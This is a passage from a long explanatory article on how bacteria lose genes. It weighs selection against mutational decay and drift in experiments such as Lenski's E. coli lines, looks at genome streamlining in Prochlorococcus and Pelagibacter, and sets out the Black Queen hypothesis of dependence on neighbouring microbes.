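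Leiby and Marx also looked for signs of random damage in the proteins. Random changes often make a protein less stable, and an unstable protein may still work at a lower temperature. At generation 50,000, there were 61 cases in which a mutator had completely lost the ability to grow on a food. Lowering the temperature from 37°C to 30°C restored growth in 35 of them, compared with only 6 of 23 cases in strains with a normal mutation rate. Mutators from generation 20,000 were not especially sensitive to temperature, so the repair defect did not directly cause the later sensitivity.

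The two accounts differ partly because one measured respiration and the other growth, and partly because Leiby and Marx could examine 30,000 more generations. Leiby and Marx also point out that populations can adapt through different mutations, with different side effects, and that the mutations with the largest benefits need not have the largest side effects. A trade-off can therefore cause losses that come late and differ between populations, which makes the timing and parallelism of losses weaker evidence of their cause. Comparing mutators with other strains gives better evidence about the overall trend, but to explain a particular loss, researchers have to rebuild the mutation on its own, as Cooper's team did for ribose.

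Some of the early evidence for trade-offs doesn't depend on the dye. Cooper measured growth rates at nine temperatures and found that, at 20°C, the average rate fell by 25% in the first 2,000 generations and no further in the next 18,000. At 42°C it fell by 16% and then by another 9%. The three mutator populations grew worst in the heat, but frozen samples from generation 2,000 showed that they were already growing more slowly there before any of them had become mutators. This weakens the case that decay caused their poor growth.

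In his 2014 commentary, Cooper accepts that the plates measure fitness less reliably than growth rate does, and that accumulated mutations turned the mutators into specialists. He still links some early losses, including those on maltose, galactose and serine, to selection. Selection and decay together explain the evidence better than either does alone. Selection caused a limited set of early losses, and decay caused most of the later ones, chiefly in populations with defective DNA repair.

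### Functions that survived

Some of the surviving functions were probably still in use. The bacteria excrete acetate while they grow, and they exhaust the glucose within a few hours of each transfer. By generation 20,000, growth had improved most consistently on acetate. In one population, some cells also live on material from burst cells. Four strains from generation 50,000 had gained the ability to grow within two days on succinate, malate and aspartate, perhaps because living or dead cells release these compounds.

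Other functions may survive because they share reactions with essential ones. Cooper notes that some steps that break down a food use the same intermediates as the steps that build new cell material. Selection preserves the shared parts even when the food is absent. Mutations that improve growth in general can also improve growth on foods the bacteria never encounter.

Leiby and Marx used a computer model of the bacteria's metabolism to measure how similar the use of each food is to the use of glucose. This similarity did not predict which functions declined, although they had expected the bacteria to lose the least similar ones. Growth also did not fall further on foods whose use depends on more DNA, even though more DNA offers more places for damaging mutations. Wenger, Piotrowski and colleagues (2011), in *Hunger Artists*, similarly found few trade-offs when they grew yeast adapted to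 scarce glucose on limited supplies of other foods.

### Spores, mating genes and large deletions

How fast other microbes lose an unused function seems to depend partly on whether its genes are switched on. In 2009 Gregory Lang, Andrew Murray and David Botstein studied yeast that reproduced without mating. Mutations that stopped the expression of 23 mating genes made the yeast fitter in these conditions, as *Unisexual reproduction promotes competition for mating partners* recounts. Losing the unused function was itself beneficial, as with ribose.

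Well-fed *Bacillus subtilis* cells keep most of the genes for spore formation switched off. Heather Maughan and her colleagues grew five populations for 6,000 generations in a rich medium that represses sporulation. Using simulations and regression, Maughan, Masel and colleagues (2007) found in *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation* that mutational decay alone could explain the loss of sporulation in four of the five.

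For decay to happen that quickly, disabling mutations must arise in roughly one cell in 6,000 per generation, about three times as often as the ribose deletions. This would require either that mutations in many different genes can disable the process or that the mutation rate has risen. A higher mutation rate is plausible, since *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication of a Bacillus subtilis* mentions that a strain from a similar earlier experiment had also accumulated mutations in DNA-repair genes.

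Maughan, Birky and Nicholson (2008), in *Transcriptome Divergence and the Loss of Plasticity in Bacillus subtilis*, inferred that smaller mutations, rather than large deletions, had disabled sporulation. In the strain whose gene activity they compared with its ancestor's, sporulation never started. Selection was certainly acting on other traits. Maughan and Nicholson (2011), in *Increased Fitness and Alteration of Metabolic Pathways during Bacillus subtilis Evolution*, report that variants with small colonies swept through four of the populations between generations 1,000 and 2,000. Such sweeps fix a few neutral mutations and eliminate the rest, so they do not change the average rate of neutral decay.

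Spore production can fall much faster when cells are still making spores. Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025), in *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, repeatedly let cultures run short of food and then transferred them to fresh medium. Spore production had dropped by the fourth transfer and kept falling until the experiment ended at the eleventh. The replicates changed in parallel, in both behaviour and genes, which suggests selection. A cell that turns into a spore just before fresh food arrives loses time that its neighbours spend dividing. But growth in rich medium does not always lead to loss; the bacteria in *Rampant loss of social traits* kept the ability to form spores, and a single mutation only changed how efficiently they did so in some conditions.

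Small populations can lose large amounts of DNA even when the loss brings no advantage. In a 2005 experiment, researchers repeatedly passed *Salmonella enterica* through bottlenecks, in which only a few cells founded the next culture, so drift was strong. The bacteria lost an average of 0.05 DNA letters per chromosome per generation, and a strain with defective DNA repair lost about 50 times as much. At the lower rate, losing 1,000 letters, the length of one gene, would take 20,000 generations on average. But the DNA disappears in rare, large pieces, and the deletions the researchers mapped ranged from 1,000 to 202,000 letters.

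*Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria*, a later paper from the same group, cautions that these results do not exclude a contribution from selection. An experiment with another bacterium, *Methylobacterium extorquens*, separated the two causes more clearly. *Repeated, Selection-Driven Genome Reduction of Accessory Genes in Experimental Populations* reports that 80% of the populations lost similar stretches of DNA, up to 10% of the genome, within 1,500 generations. The deletions did not appear in a parallel experiment that let mutations accumulate with little selection. When the researchers recreated them, the deletions improved growth in the conditions where they had evolved and reduced it in others. The advantage came from losing particular genes, not from having a shorter genome.

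## Small genomes in abundant ocean bacteria

By contrast, many biologists think that a short genome is itself an advantage for two of the most abundant bacteria in the sea. They think selection shrank these genomes by favouring cells with less DNA, a process called *genome streamlining*. If they are right, selection can remove even tiny disadvantages from a free-living organism, but recent work on one of the two bacteria suggests that its genome shrank through genetic drift instead.

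*Pelagibacter* belongs to SAR11, the ocean's most abundant group of bacteria that feed on organic matter. *Prochlorococcus* is the most numerous photosynthetic organism. It lives in nutrient-poor water between about 40°N and 40°S, often at more than 100,000 cells per millilitre, according to *Accelerated evolution associated with genome reduction in a free-living prokaryote* (Dufresne, Garczarek and Partensky, 2005).

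Free-living bacteria usually have genomes of 3 to 6 million base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. *Trophic Specialization Results in Genomic Reduction in Free-Living Marine Idiomarina Bacteria* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2019) compares a strain of *Pelagibacter* with three deep-sea bacteria whose genomes are near the top of that range. The gene counts for those three are estimates based on percentages in the paper's data.

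| Bacterium | Base pairs | Protein-coding genes | Non-coding DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pelagibacter ubique* | 1.31 million | 1,354 | 2.9% |
| *Paraglaciecola chathamensis* | 5.26 million | about 4,700 | 12.5% |
| *Colwellia psychrerythraea* | 5.37 million | about 4,900 | 14.2% |
| *Shewanella piezotolerans* | 5.39 million | about 4,900 | 15.6% |

Neighbouring genes in *Pelagibacter* are typically three base pairs apart, and the first analysis of its genome found no pseudogenes and no genes left behind by viruses. Martínez-Cano, Reyes-Prieto and colleagues (2015) report in *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* that *Prochlorococcus* genomes range from about 1.6 to 2.7 million base pairs, and that the smallest have as few as 1,716 protein-coding genes.

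### The case for streamlining

Surface water in the open ocean contains very little nitrogen or phosphorus, and DNA contains both. Dufresne and colleagues estimate that the *Prochlorococcus* strain MED4 lost about 31% of an ancestral genome of 2.4 million base pairs, which cuts the nitrogen and phosphorus in each copy by about the same proportion. Its DNA also came to contain more of the letters A and T. An A–T pair has seven nitrogen atoms and a G–C pair has eight, but going from 50% G–C pairs to 31% saves less than 3% of the nitrogen, so most of the saving comes from the shorter genome. Proteins contain nitrogen too, so a cell that loses an active gene also saves the nitrogen it would have used to make that gene's protein.

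A smaller genome also fits into a smaller cell. Cells absorb nutrients through their surface, and halving a round cell's diameter doubles its surface area per unit of volume. In a smaller photosynthetic cell, the pigments also shade one another less. The space DNA takes up matters in cells this small. *Pelagibacter* has a volume of 0.019 to 0.039 cubic micrometres. Based on the width of the double helix, its bare DNA fills roughly 4% to 7% of that volume, and a genome of 5 million base pairs would fill 14% to 28%.

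Selection can favour such savings only if they are large enough to outweigh drift. Zhang, Hellweger and Luo (2024), in *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus with an unusually low effective population size*, cite an effective population size (Ne) of 16.8 million for one group of *Prochlorococcus*. The drift limit, which is 1/Ne in bacteria, is therefore 6 in 100 million. By the energy accounting described earlier, 1,000 unused DNA letters reduce a typical bacterium's fitness by about 2 in a million, some 35 times that limit. Selection could therefore favour a deletion of only about 30 letters, or even fewer in a cell as small as *Prochlorococcus*.

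Martínez-Cano and colleagues describe work on *Salmonella* in which several strains with large deletions grew better than the original strain. But as in *Methylobacterium*, the benefits depended on which part of the genome was missing, so they may not have come from having less DNA.

### Population size when the genome shrank

An Ne of 16.8 million is surprisingly low for such a common organism. At 100,000 cells per millilitre, a glass of seawater could hold that many cells. Researchers estimate Ne by measuring the mutation rate in the laboratory and then counting how often wild cells differ at sites where mutations have little effect on fitness. The share of these sites at which two cells differ should be about 2 × Ne × the mutation rate per site. Population crashes and the spread of beneficial mutations both reduce this diversity, because they leave most living cells descended from a few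 recent ancestors.

The estimates are also the reverse of what the streamlining argument implies, because the species with the smaller genome has the lower Ne. Zhang and colleagues report values of 110 million to 220 million for four marine bacteria with larger genomes, about ten times the figure for *Prochlorococcus*. Only a handful of species have suitable data, so this comparison could change. A bigger problem is that most of the gene loss in *Prochlorococcus* happened long ago, and its present Ne may be a poor guide to its Ne at that time.

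Sun and Blanchard (2014), in *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus*, tried to measure selection during this early period. They arranged 12 *Prochlorococcus* genomes and 6 from its close relative *Synechococcus* on an evolutionary tree and inferred which genes each ancestor had. They then tracked 1,641 ancestral genes that all of their main *Synechococcus* strains still carry. *Prochlorococcus* lost 259 of these genes on the first two branches after it split from *Synechococcus*, but only 26 and 56 on the next two branches leading to the strains that live in bright surface water.

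Sun and Blanchard estimated the strength of selection on each branch using the ratio dN/dS, which compares the rate of DNA changes that alter a protein (dN) with the rate of silent changes, which do not (dS). Selection removes many protein-altering changes but has little effect on silent ones, so a lower ratio suggests more effective selection. The ratio was 0.226 in *Synechococcus* and between about 0.08 and 0.12 on most *Prochlorococcus* branches. It fell to 0.001 on the second branch, during the heaviest gene loss. Sun and Blanchard concluded that the population had been very large and that selection had favoured cells that needed fewer resources.

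They also found that the lost genes had higher ratios than the retained ones, which suggests that the lost genes contributed less to fitness. But drift would produce the same pattern, because it also removes weakly useful genes most easily. Effective selection doesn't shrink a genome by itself, because in a large population it preserves even slightly beneficial genes unless the burden of carrying them outweighs the benefit.

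Zhang and colleagues used a different ratio that does not involve silent changes. It compares changes that replace an amino acid in a protein with a chemically dissimilar one, called radical changes, to those that replace it with a similar one. Radical changes tend to be more harmful, so an excess of them throughout the genome suggests that selection was failing to remove harmful mutations. The group had earlier found such an excess in the *Prochlorococcus* lineages with reduced genomes and traced it to their common ancestor.

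To find out how small a population would produce this excess, the researchers simulated cells that grew, divided, mutated and exchanged DNA. Each mutation had a random fitness effect, with larger effects for greater chemical differences. They ran the simulation at several population sizes for the equivalent of more than 300 million years. The proportion of radical changes rose only when Ne fell to between 10,000 and 100,000, or below. Changing the growth rate did not alter this threshold, and simulations of three other bacteria gave a similar one. Zhang and colleagues compare these population sizes to those of bacteria that live inside hosts, in which drift is a major cause of gene loss.

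Zhang's group attributes the small population to Snowball Earth, when ice covered most of the planet more than 600 million years ago. Living *Prochlorococcus* rarely grow below about 10°C, so their ancestors may have survived only in isolated refuges, such as channels of brine in sea ice. The reconstructed genomes gained almost no genes then, which suggests that cells rarely exchanged DNA. Without exchange, a small population accumulates harmful mutations that it cannot easily shed, a process called Muller's ratchet. This explanation depends on the dating. Dufresne and colleagues had estimated from the divergence of one slowly changing gene that *Prochlorococcus* split from *Synechococcus* only about 150 million years ago, long after the ice had gone. Zhang's group calibrated its timeline with fossils and found that the result held under several alternative assumptions.

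Sun and Blanchard's lowest ratio, 0.001, is on the same branch where Zhang and colleagues infer a tiny population, so the two accounts cannot both be right about the population's size. The ratio may be too low. Dufresne and colleagues could not calculate dN/dS between any pair of their four genomes because silent sites had changed so often that later changes had overwritten earlier ones. Sun and Blanchard's tree reduces this problem by dividing the history into shorter steps, but the ratio would still be too low if they overestimated silent changes on this old branch. The simulation's threshold for Ne is also uncertain, because drift depends on the product of Ne and s. If real mutations had a tenth of the assumed effect, the threshold would be about ten times higher. On balance, the evidence favours a small population, although its exact size is uncertain.

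In a small population, selection would not remove the slightest burdens, but it could still remove larger ones. With an Ne of 100,000, the drift limit is 1 in 100,000, and with 10,000 it is 1 in 10,000. In a typical bacterium, carrying 1,000 unused letters of DNA reduces fitness by 5 to 50 times too little to matter at these population sizes. In a cell as small as *Prochlorococcus*, the reduction might come close to the limit at the higher Ne. But a useless protein that takes 0.1% of the cell's energy would reduce fitness by about 7 in 10,000, enough for selection to remove its gene even in the smaller population.

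A higher mutation rate could also have caused the loss. In a simple model, selection cannot maintain a gene if mutations disable it at a rate greater than its benefit s, however large the population. *Prochlorococcus* lost several DNA-repair genes early on. But Zhang and colleagues note that one of the groups whose genomes shrank most now has a mutation rate similar to those of other ocean bacteria. They also note that mutator populations in Lenski's experiment lost only 1% to 3% of their genomes. The rate may have been higher in the past, but there is little direct evidence for this.

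None of this settles why *Pelagibacter* has a small genome. In SAR11, the group it belongs to, exchange of DNA between cells introduces about 60 times as many genetic differences as mutation does, compared with one to three times as many in *Prochlorococcus*. Frequent exchange separates harmful mutations from useful ones, which makes selection more effective, so Zhang and colleagues accept that selection may have done more to shape SAR11.

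### Simulated genomes and living relatives

In a computer experiment, researchers can change population size and mutation rate separately. Luiselli, Rouzaud-Cornabas and colleagues (2024), in *Genome Streamlining*, used Aevol, a program that simulates bacteria with genomes of about 14,000 letters. Genes determine each bacterium's traits, and fitness depends on how closely those traits match a target. The researchers took five lines that had evolved for 10 million generations in populations of 1,024, changed the conditions, and followed them for another 2 million generations.

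When the population was 16 times larger, the genomes lost non-coding DNA but kept nearly all their coding DNA, so the coding share rose from 69% to 88%. Raising the mutation rate 16-fold instead also brought the coding share to 88%, but the genomes lost coding DNA as well. The product of population size and mutation rate largely determined the coding share, while the total length of the genome depended on each of them separately.

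In this model, carrying extra DNA used no energy or materials. The genomes shrank because spare DNA gives large deletions, duplications and rearrangements more places to begin, and some of these reach into genes. Parents with less spare DNA therefore had more undamaged offspring. After the 16-fold rise in the mutation rate, the share of offspring that kept their parent's exact fitness fell from 92% to 26%. The surviving lineages were those that shortened their genomes, even though they at first became less well matched to the target. So a dense genome doesn't prove that selection favored using fewer nutrients.

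*Prochlorococcus* lost many genes, which these results suggest a larger population alone would not explain. Luiselli and colleagues suggest a larger population combined with a slightly higher mutation rate. Their results also count against the drift explanation, because simulated genomes grew longer in smaller populations, even when deletions were twice as common as duplications. Genomes did shrink, to about 7,600 letters, when the population was 16 times smaller and the mutation rate 16 times higher, but only 63% of what remained was coding. A population that collapsed and later recovered might have lost genes during the collapse and noncoding DNA during the recovery, but the experiments did not test this.

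Comparing living relatives shows that life in the open ocean does not always shrink a genome. Liu, Brinkhoff and Simon (2025), in *Ecogenomics and functional biogeography of the Roseobacter group in the global oceans*, assembled 653 genomes of the *Roseobacter* group from DNA in seawater and from single cells. Genomes in the group, including those of cultured strains, range from 1.45 to 6.33 million base pairs. Several lineages on separate parts of the evolutionary tree have small genomes with few G–C pairs. In one cluster, most *Pseudoplanktomarina* species have genomes of 2.3 million base pairs, while those of the related genus *Planktomarina* appear to have expanded to as many as 3.1 million. Liu and colleagues link the expansion to weaker nutrient limitation.

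The researchers infer streamlining from present-day genomes and did not estimate past population sizes, so drift remains a possible explanation here too. They also caution that a low share of pseudogenes is weak evidence of streamlining, since some fast-growing and disease-causing bacteria have an equally low share. Their survey suggests that the usual figure for bacterial genome size, 3 to 6 million base pairs, is biased towards bacteria that grow well in the laboratory. Representative genomes from the sea averaged 3.2 million base pairs, compared with 4.1 million for the cultured strains.

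Bacteria can also change their diet as they lose genes. The *Idiomarina* bacteria that Qin and colleagues studied have genomes of about 2.6 million base pairs, roughly half the size of many of their relatives' genomes. Their common ancestor lost 685 groups of related genes and gained 135. Many of the losses, then and later, affected the use of sugars, while genes for using proteins increased. One deep-sea strain grew on glucose but on none of the other carbohydrates tested, and it grew faster on the milk protein casein than a relative with twice as much DNA did. The researchers could not tell whether the loss of sugar genes caused the specialisation in proteins or followed it. They found no excess of radical changes, so drift is a less likely explanation here than in *Prochlorococcus*.

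### Regulation and changed conditions

Unlike *Pelagibacter*, *Idiomarina* kept much of the machinery for adjusting to its surroundings. Bacteria switch on sets of genes with proteins called sigma factors, which guide the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. *Pelagibacter* has only four sigma factors, while the three *Idiomarina* genomes encode 10 to 14 and the three larger genomes in the table encode 8 to 19. *Idiomarina* can also swim, and it grows quickly in rich medium, whereas *Pelagibacter* never becomes dense enough to cloud the liquid it grows in.

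Streamlined ocean bacteria also have fewer two-component systems, pairs of proteins that detect changes outside the cell and adjust gene activity in response. *Phosphoproteomics reveals essential regulatory roles of phosphorylation in marine oligotrophic bacteria* (2025) argues that these bacteria still regulate proteins after making them, by attaching phosphate groups. *Prochlorococcus* has also lost catalase, an enzyme that breaks down toxic hydrogen peroxide, and relies on neighbouring bacteria to remove it.

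Cheng, Bennett and colleagues (2026) examined 470 SAR11 genomes in *Cell cycle dysregulation of globally important SAR11 bacteria resulting from environmental perturbation* and found that many have lost important genes for controlling the cell cycle, which coordinates the copying of DNA with division. When conditions changed, cells kept copying their DNA without dividing properly. They accumulated extra chromosomes, swelled and died, even when nutrients increased, as the University of Texas Marine Science Institute explains in *When a Survival Strategy Backfires*.

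Cameron Thrash, who led the work, told USC Dornsife that these bacteria "may have evolved themselves into a bit of a trap". The missing genes plausibly explain the failed divisions, but the team has not yet worked out the molecular mechanism. A more direct test would be to restore a missing gene and check whether the cells then divide normally.

*Prochlorococcus* also tolerates heat less well than biologists had assumed. Many expected it to thrive in a warmer ocean because it does so well in the tropics. *Future ocean warming may cause large reductions in Prochlorococcus biomass and productivity* (Ribalet, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed measurements of about 800 billion plankton cells, collected across the Pacific over ten years. *Prochlorococcus* divided faster as the water warmed to 28°C, but above that its division rate dropped sharply. The study's models project that its tropical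 populations will shrink by 17% to 51% by 2100, depending on the amount of warming (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The measurements cannot show whether the bacterium would tolerate more heat if it had kept the genes it lost.

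## Gene loss that leaves bacteria dependent on their neighbours

A bacterium saves resources by losing genes, but losing one it needs should kill it. Yet *Prochlorococcus* has lost catalase, an enzyme that breaks down toxic hydrogen peroxide, even though sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide every day near the sea surface, where it lives. *The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) proposes that a cell can lose a vital function if its neighbours still perform it and some of the benefit leaks out to the cell.

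The name comes from the card game Hearts, in which players usually try to score as few points as possible. The queen of spades is worth as many points as all the other cards combined, so everyone tries to avoid taking it, but one player has to. The name also alludes to the older Red Queen hypothesis, about species that must keep evolving just to keep up with their enemies.

The hypothesis applies to functions that are costly, leaky and vital to the community. Morris and colleagues call the cells that still perform such a function "helpers" and those that have stopped "beneficiaries". The two need not be related or even belong to the same species. Hesse and O'Brien (2024), in *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, object to calling this cooperation, because helpers are just the lineages that haven't lost the gene. They repeat a comparison with elephants,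 whose dung benefits dung beetles although elephants did not evolve to produce it for them.

Converting nitrogen gas into a usable form may be another such function. It takes a lot of energy, some of the product leaks out of the cell, and the species that do it make up less than 1% of the ocean's cyanobacteria, the group that includes *Prochlorococcus*.

### Catalase and hydrogen peroxide

Hydrogen peroxide crosses cell membranes about as easily as water. A cell that destroys the peroxide inside itself therefore also lowers the concentration outside, which unavoidably protects its neighbours.

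In *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes for Growth*, Morris, Johnson and colleagues (2011) tested whether this protection explains why other bacteria help *Prochlorococcus* grow. A sparse culture grew very poorly on its own in medium with 0.2 micromoles of peroxide per litre. It grew well alongside the marine bacterium *Alteromonas*, and also in medium from which the researchers had filtered out *Alteromonas* after a day. When they put the peroxide back into the filtered medium, the improvement disappeared. Removing peroxide was therefore the main way *Alteromonas* helped in these cultures, although *Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus* reports that it also releases material that improves growth.

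Catalase contains a lot of iron, which is scarce in much of the ocean. Morris and colleagues estimated that a mutant without it would need about 0.2% less iron. If growth rises by the same percentage and cells divide once a day, the mutants gain about 0.14% on the rest of the population each day. Starting from one cell, they would make up 99% of a population of 10²⁵ cells in less than 125 years. This assumes an evenly mixed ocean, a constant population and enough helpers to keep peroxide low throughout.

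Morris and colleagues also assumed that *Prochlorococcus* populations had always been too large for drift to matter, but Zhang's simulations have since cast doubt on this. Even with an effective population size of only 10,000, though, an advantage of 0.14% per generation is 14 times the level below which drift outweighs selection. Selection could therefore have removed catalase from a population that small, provided iron was scarce and helpers were present.

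Bacteria have often passed the catalase gene to one another, and *Prochlorococcus* strains carry many genes that they seem to have acquired this way. Yet none of the genomes that Morris and colleagues examined contained the catalase gene. If the gene were useful on balance, some strains would probably have regained it. Its absence suggests that selection now acts against it, whatever caused the original loss.

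### Why some cells keep the function

Losing a function pays only while enough helpers remain. Morris and colleagues compare the benefit of the loss, B, with its cost, C. If the ancestor needs Q_A units of a scarce resource and the mutant needs Q_M, then

B = (Q_A − Q_M) / Q_A.

The cost is the growth the mutant forgoes because it receives too little protection. Suppose that it needs an amount k_M to grow at full speed, receives only k, and cannot live without any. If growth rises in proportion to k, then

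C = (k_M − k) / k_M.

When k reaches k_M, the cost is zero. The loss spreads as long as B is greater than C.

The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. Losing the function saves 2%, and a population of only helpers would leak five times as much protection as a beneficiary needs.

| Helpers in the population | Protection a beneficiary receives, as a share of its need | Cost of the loss (C) | Net advantage of the loss (B − C) |
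|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500% | 0% | +2% |
| 50% | 250% | 0% | +2% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | +2% |
| 19.6% | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 19% | 95% | 5% | −3% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | −48% |

Beneficiaries spread until helpers make up 19.6% of the population. If helpers fall below that share, they grow faster than beneficiaries and recover. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, because each type does better when it is rare. The helpers' share depends much more on leakiness than on the saving. If the helpers leaked ten times as much, they would settle at about 2%.

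This balance requires helpers to keep some of the benefit. In the example, they protect their own interiors and grow normally even when protection is scarce elsewhere. If every cell received the same protection, helpers would always grow 2% more slowly than beneficiaries, and the function would disappear. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* also cautions that adaptive gene loss does not guarantee stable coexistence.

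Despite the balance, a mutant that has lost the function can completely replace its ancestor when unrelated species supply enough protection and don't compete with the mutant. This would explain why the whole *Prochlorococcus* genus lacks catalase while other microbes in the same water still have it.

Beneficiaries may also lose further functions. Each loss reduces the cell's total needs, so the next saving of the same size is a larger share of what remains. Morris and colleagues suggest that helpers could therefore end up performing several functions for the community, much as a Hearts player can win by taking every scoring card ("shooting the moon").

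Existing differences between lineages can affect which one becomes the helper. Hesse and O’Brien describe an experiment by Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues with two strains of *E. coli* that lived on different sugars, galactose and mannose. Both strains began with a gene for breaking down the antibiotic ampicillin. In 15 of 18 populations, the galactose strain became sensitive to ampicillin and relied on the mannose strain to remove it. The mannose strain had less natural resistance, so it benefited more from keeping the gene.

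### Bacteria that came to need amino acids

D'Souza and Kost (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, watched dependence evolve in *E. coli* that could initially make all 20 amino acids in its proteins. For 2,000 generations, they grew eight populations with these amino acids in the medium and eight without them. At intervals, they tested 1,000 colonies from each population for auxotrophs, cells that can no longer make everything they need. The table gives the results for the populations given amino acids.

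| Generation | Populations with auxotrophs | Auxotrophs' share of those populations |
|---|---|---|
| 250 and 500 | 0 of 8 | none detected |
| 1,000 | 4 of 8 | 0.8% to 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 2 of 8 | 5.7% to 20% |
| 2,000 | 6 of 8 | 0.6% to 7.5% |

By the end, these auxotrophs needed ten amino acids on average, and some needed all 20. Auxotrophs also appeared in three of the eight populations that weren't given amino acids, but they made up about 1% to 2% of those populations and typically needed only one or two amino acids.

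The 28 auxotrophs tested from populations supplied with amino acids were fitter than the ancestor when the medium contained amino acids and less fit when it didn't. But losing the ability to make amino acids might not explain their advantage, because the strains had other mutations too, and evolved cells that still made all their amino acids also outcompeted the ancestor. D'Souza and Kost therefore tested individual mutations in the ancestor. Of seven that caused dependence, four clearly increased fitness when amino acids were available, so selection favoured at least some of the losses.

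Most of the mutations that could be linked to amino acids affected genes that regulate amino acid production. Only one of the sequenced auxotrophs had lost genes directly involved in making an amino acid.

Auxotrophs never took over a population, even with a daily supply of amino acids. When D'Souza and Kost mixed auxotrophs and self-sufficient cells from the same population at a ratio of 1 to 100, whichever type was rarer became more common, with or without supplied amino acids. Without the supply, auxotrophs could not grow alone, but beside their self-sufficient relatives they grew about as well as they did alone with supplied amino acids. The relatives were evidently providing amino acids, which explains how auxotrophs could persist in a medium that contained none.

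In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026) found much less help between neighbours. They made *E. coli* mutants that lacked a gene for making methionine, proline or tryptophan, and placed a few among normal cells in tiny chambers under a microscope. When the medium contained the missing amino acid, the mutants doubled every 46 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for normal cells. Without it, the mutants took about three hours to double, while normal cells took one.

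Clustering also slowed the mutants' growth. When the share of mutants among the cells within 5 micrometres rose by ten percentage points, a mutant grew 7% to 12% more slowly. The researchers used a mathematical model to estimate that normal cells would have to leak about 25 times as much for the mutants to outgrow them.

Growth conditions probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. D'Souza and Kost's cultures grew for a full day in a closed volume, where leaked amino acids could accumulate. In Ramesh and colleagues' chambers, fresh medium flowed past continuously and cells exchanged amino acids only over very short distances. The cells also grew steadily, so few starved or burst, which would have released more amino acids. In the sea, viruses burst an estimated 20% to 40% of bacteria every day. Leakage from healthy neighbours may therefore be too weak to start the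 process in many places, but dead cells or decaying matter could supply enough amino acids.

### Dependence in natural communities

Experiments suggest that more than one kind of ocean microbe protects *Prochlorococcus* from peroxide. Calfee, Bowden and Zinser (2025), in *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*, grew it with other microbes at densities typical of the open ocean. A peroxide dose of 0.35 micromoles per litre, similar to that from rainfall, cut a population grown alone 100-fold. *Synechococcus*, which competes with *Prochlorococcus* for light and nutrients, reduced the losses tenfold, and *Alteromonas* prevented them entirely.

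Calfee and colleagues then estimated how much of the peroxide in the sea each group removes. At 100,000 cells per millilitre, bacteria like *Alteromonas* would remove about 89% of it. At a tenth of that density, their share would fall to 46%, and *Synechococcus* and small algae would remove the rest. The researchers treated one *Alteromonas* strain as typical of all bacteria that feed on organic matter, but many of these may remove less peroxide or none.

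Evidence from other habitats is less direct. *Metagenomic characterization of the metabolism, evolution, and global distribution of Candidatus Accumulibacter* reconstructed the metabolism of 136 strains of a wastewater bacterium from their genomes. In about 40% of the models, the strain needed at least one amino acid from outside. Dependence on an amino acid was more closely related to its position in the metabolic network than to the energy needed to make it, which counts against explaining the dependence simply as a way to save energy.

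Biologists disagree about how common such dependence is. By some estimates, up to 99.9% of bacterial species do not grow in laboratory culture. Missing neighbours could be the reason, but so could unsuitable laboratory conditions, as Hesse and O'Brien point out. Help is rare in tests on pairs of cultured species, but a species that grows alone in the laboratory is unlikely to need it. Genome surveys overestimate dependence when a cell uses an undiscovered pathway, and underestimate it when they miss regulatory mutations like those in D'Souza and Kost's experiment.

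### Other causes of dependence

The gene loss that makes a bacterium dependent on its neighbours may have been neutral rather than beneficial. *Metabolic Complementation in Bacterial Communities* describes neutral loss as one way that bacteria confined inside hosts come to rely on one another.

Bacteria can also become dependent by gaining a function. In cross-feeding, a bacterium acquires the ability to live on another's waste, which requires no loss of function. Hesse and O'Brien note that most evidence for the Black Queen hypothesis comes from comparing present-day genomes, and such comparisons often cannot distinguish a gain from a loss.

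Cooperation can also come before dependence evolves. *Enhanced metabolic entanglement emerges during the evolution of an interkingdom microbial community* describes yeast and *E. coli* that researchers had engineered to exchange the amino acids arginine and histidine. After the partners had evolved together, the researchers gave the yeast back its ability to make arginine. It still grew better with the bacterium than alone, whereas ancestral yeast with the same ability restored did not. During the exchange, the yeast had developed a need for the bacterium beyond arginine.

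To tell these causes apart, researchers first have to determine whether the ancestor had the function, then delete the gene on its own and compete the mutant against its parent with helpers at several frequencies. Under the Black Queen hypothesis, the mutant should win when helpers are common and lose when they are rare. If the loss is neutral, the mutant should have no advantage even when helpers are common. The test would be difficult for catalase because the expected advantage is so small that the ratio of the two strains would change by only about 15% after 100 generations.

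### When the helpers disappear

Morris and colleagues simulated the loss of helpers by filtering the microbes out of surface water from 11 sites in the Atlantic and Pacific and leaving the water in sunlight for a day. Peroxide rose from about 0.1 to an average of 0.8 micromoles per litre, a concentration that killed strains from all three groups of *Prochlorococcus* found near the surface.

Hydrogen peroxide damages *Prochlorococcus* too quickly for the population to evolve a defence. Calfee and colleagues found that 12 hours at 0.6 micromoles per litre killed 99% of the cells, although the deaths became visible only later. The simulated rainfall was a milder dose, and about 1% of the population grown alone survived it and was growing again by the sixth day. Dense populations can also remove some peroxide themselves, despite having no catalase.

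Over longer periods, a lineage might recover a lost function by taking up the gene from another bacterium or by adapting a different gene. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* describes an earlier study of 62 *E. coli* strains, each missing a gene it needed to make amino acids. Copies of the missing gene restored growth, and in 11 strains, so did extra copies of a different gene. However, the researchers had supplied these copies, and the study did not determine how often natural mutations could have the same effect.

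Cells that have kept all their leaky functions do not depend on neighbours for them. *The pan-genome as a shared genomic resource* argues that these cells grow more slowly in ordinary times but have the advantage after a population crash, when dependent cells may find no helpers among the few survivors.

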